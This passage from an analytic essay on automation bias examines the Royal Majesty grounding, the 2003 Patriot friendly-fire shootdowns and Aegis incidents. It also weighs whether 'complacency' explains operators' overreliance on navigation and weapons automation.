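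The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. The lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the second buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The ship struck the shoal at 22:25.

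Just before the impact, the master had switched on the other radar at the 12-mile range and found Nantucket less than 10 miles away. A depth alarm could have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but it was still set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3.

#### An information-automation case

The crew relied mainly on a displayed position, which is information automation, and no aid recommended a new course. The autopilot was also steering, so the case was not information automation alone, but a helmsman steering by the same map would probably have drifted just as far. People can therefore stop using the view outside when an aid only shows their position, even if their own safety is at stake.

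The second officer comes closest to strong automation bias, since he knew about the lights and the missing buoy and still relied on the GPS. But he may not have understood what the lights meant.

Earlier GPS failures had been easy to notice because the map jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded, so the officers had learned to wait for the alarm. During these brief interruptions they had also seen "SOL" and "DR" many times, and may have learned to ignore them. In the life-support simulation, too, experience of one kind of failure did little to protect people against another.

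### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three crew members. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) explains that Patriot's designers built decision-making logic into the weapon, which made its operators supervisors of an automated process. Its semi-automatic and automatic modes are both decision automation. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats for the operator to engage, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

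The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and fired when they got no reply.

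The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. The two figures are compatible if the longer one includes the query and the missile's flight. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

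#### What the crew could check

The battery's crew had little to check the classification against. MIT Technology Review describes a control station that displays the computers' conclusions as icons. The Tornado's encrypted identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the aircrew could not see. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wide picture of the airspace.

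Even the missing reply was weak confirmation. The computer had already used it as one reason to classify the track as a missile, so the crew's query partly repeated the computer's own test. The hourly fixes on the Royal Majesty were weak confirmation for the same reason.

A commission error requires available evidence that contradicts the aid, and the inquiry's account contains very little such evidence. The track's speed or height might have looked wrong to an expert, but the crew's training covered generic threats, not false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. It is therefore doubtful that the Tornado case is automation bias in the strict sense.

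The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down in April. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all took it for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement adds little confirmation if all three groups started from the same kind of computer classification.

#### Rare missiles and many friendly aircraft

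The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Over 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If, for example, the software had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have given about four false warnings along with nine true ones, making nearly a third of them false. Operators who had practised mainly against real threats would have had no reason to expect so many false warnings.

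The Board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control. More control will help only if the operators also have something to check. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also let some of the officers' skills in tracking other aircraft decline.

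The Patriot cases also don't isolate the effect of a recommendation. The computer misclassified an aircraft as a missile, which is an error in information analysis. The label described a state, but the rules of engagement and the crew's training tied that state to one response, much as pilots associate an engine-fire warning with shutting the engine down.

### The same automation in two services

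Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. The two have similar modes, from manual identification to automatic firing that a person can halt, but the services use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics described the training as rote drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track and can do so manually even in an autonomous mode.

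Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy's favoured human ones. If so, training and procedures can change how much people rely on an aid even when its functions stay much the same. But the difference between the services may shrink under time pressure. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned sailors that identification equipment can malfunction, but also told them to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they do not receive the correct reply. The Patriot crew acted on much the same assumption.

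In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They present this as a bias against the automation, but the crew may have misread the display rather than distrusted it. They were fighting Iranian ships and had warnings of an attack, so they may have expected a hostile aircraft.

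In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship had misidentified the aircraft and that officials called the incident preventable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

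These incidents can't show which service's approach is safer. They come from different wars, and the number of deaths depends heavily on whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft each system tracked and how often its crews corrected a wrong identification.

### Cases that ended badly

Most accident reports have the same gap. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine casualties in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35%. A researcher would also need to know how common this is on ships that arrive safely to judge whether it raises the risk. The Royal Majesty's officers had probably plotted their position from GPS alone on earlier voyages, but nobody investigates voyages that end safely. There is also no comparison group of officers who had the same broken cable but a different display.

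Investigators have to infer after an accident what people were paying attention to. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen "SOL" or "DR" during their watches, although they knew what the letters meant. They had read coordinates from the same small screen every hour, so the NTSB concluded that they had read the numbers without attending to the letters. But an officer might also have noticed the letters and forgotten them, or noticed them and not wanted to admit it. The Patriot record is even more limited, and the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

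The NTSB's explanation of the grounding does not independently support the laboratory findings. The investigators cited the 1993 monitoring experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh and the work of Mosier and Skitka to explain the officers' behaviour, so the grounding fits those theories partly because the investigators used them to interpret it.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object to using complacency as an explanation. They call it a folk model, an everyday idea that names an outcome without identifying the process behind it. An investigator may say that officers missed a drift because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the drift. Calling it "overreliance" or "overconfidence" only changes the label, and no observation could prove the explanation wrong.

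In their reply, *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) argue that these three concepts rest on a large body of experiments and that researchers can measure them separately from performance, through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires. Eye-tracking and click-log records can also measure complacency separately from performance if researchers compare them with a standard for checking.

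The reply answers the objection for experiments that take such measurements. Whether it also works for accidents depends on what evidence survives. On the Royal Majesty, the plotted fixes, the depth alarm's setting and the testimony about Loran-C and the radar range are all evidence of which sources the officers used. The NTSB could compare this with the traditional practice of using at least two independent sources of position, so its finding of overreliance does more than restate that the ship ran aground. But calling this overreliance doesn't explain why the officers abandoned that practice, and the NTSB could only suggest that years of reliable GPS had made it seem unnecessary.

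The published inquiry into the Tornado shootdown gives no comparable record of what the Patriot operators examined in the minute they had to decide whether to fire. Calling them complacent would imply that they should have checked more, but the inquiry identified hardly anything they could have checked in that time.
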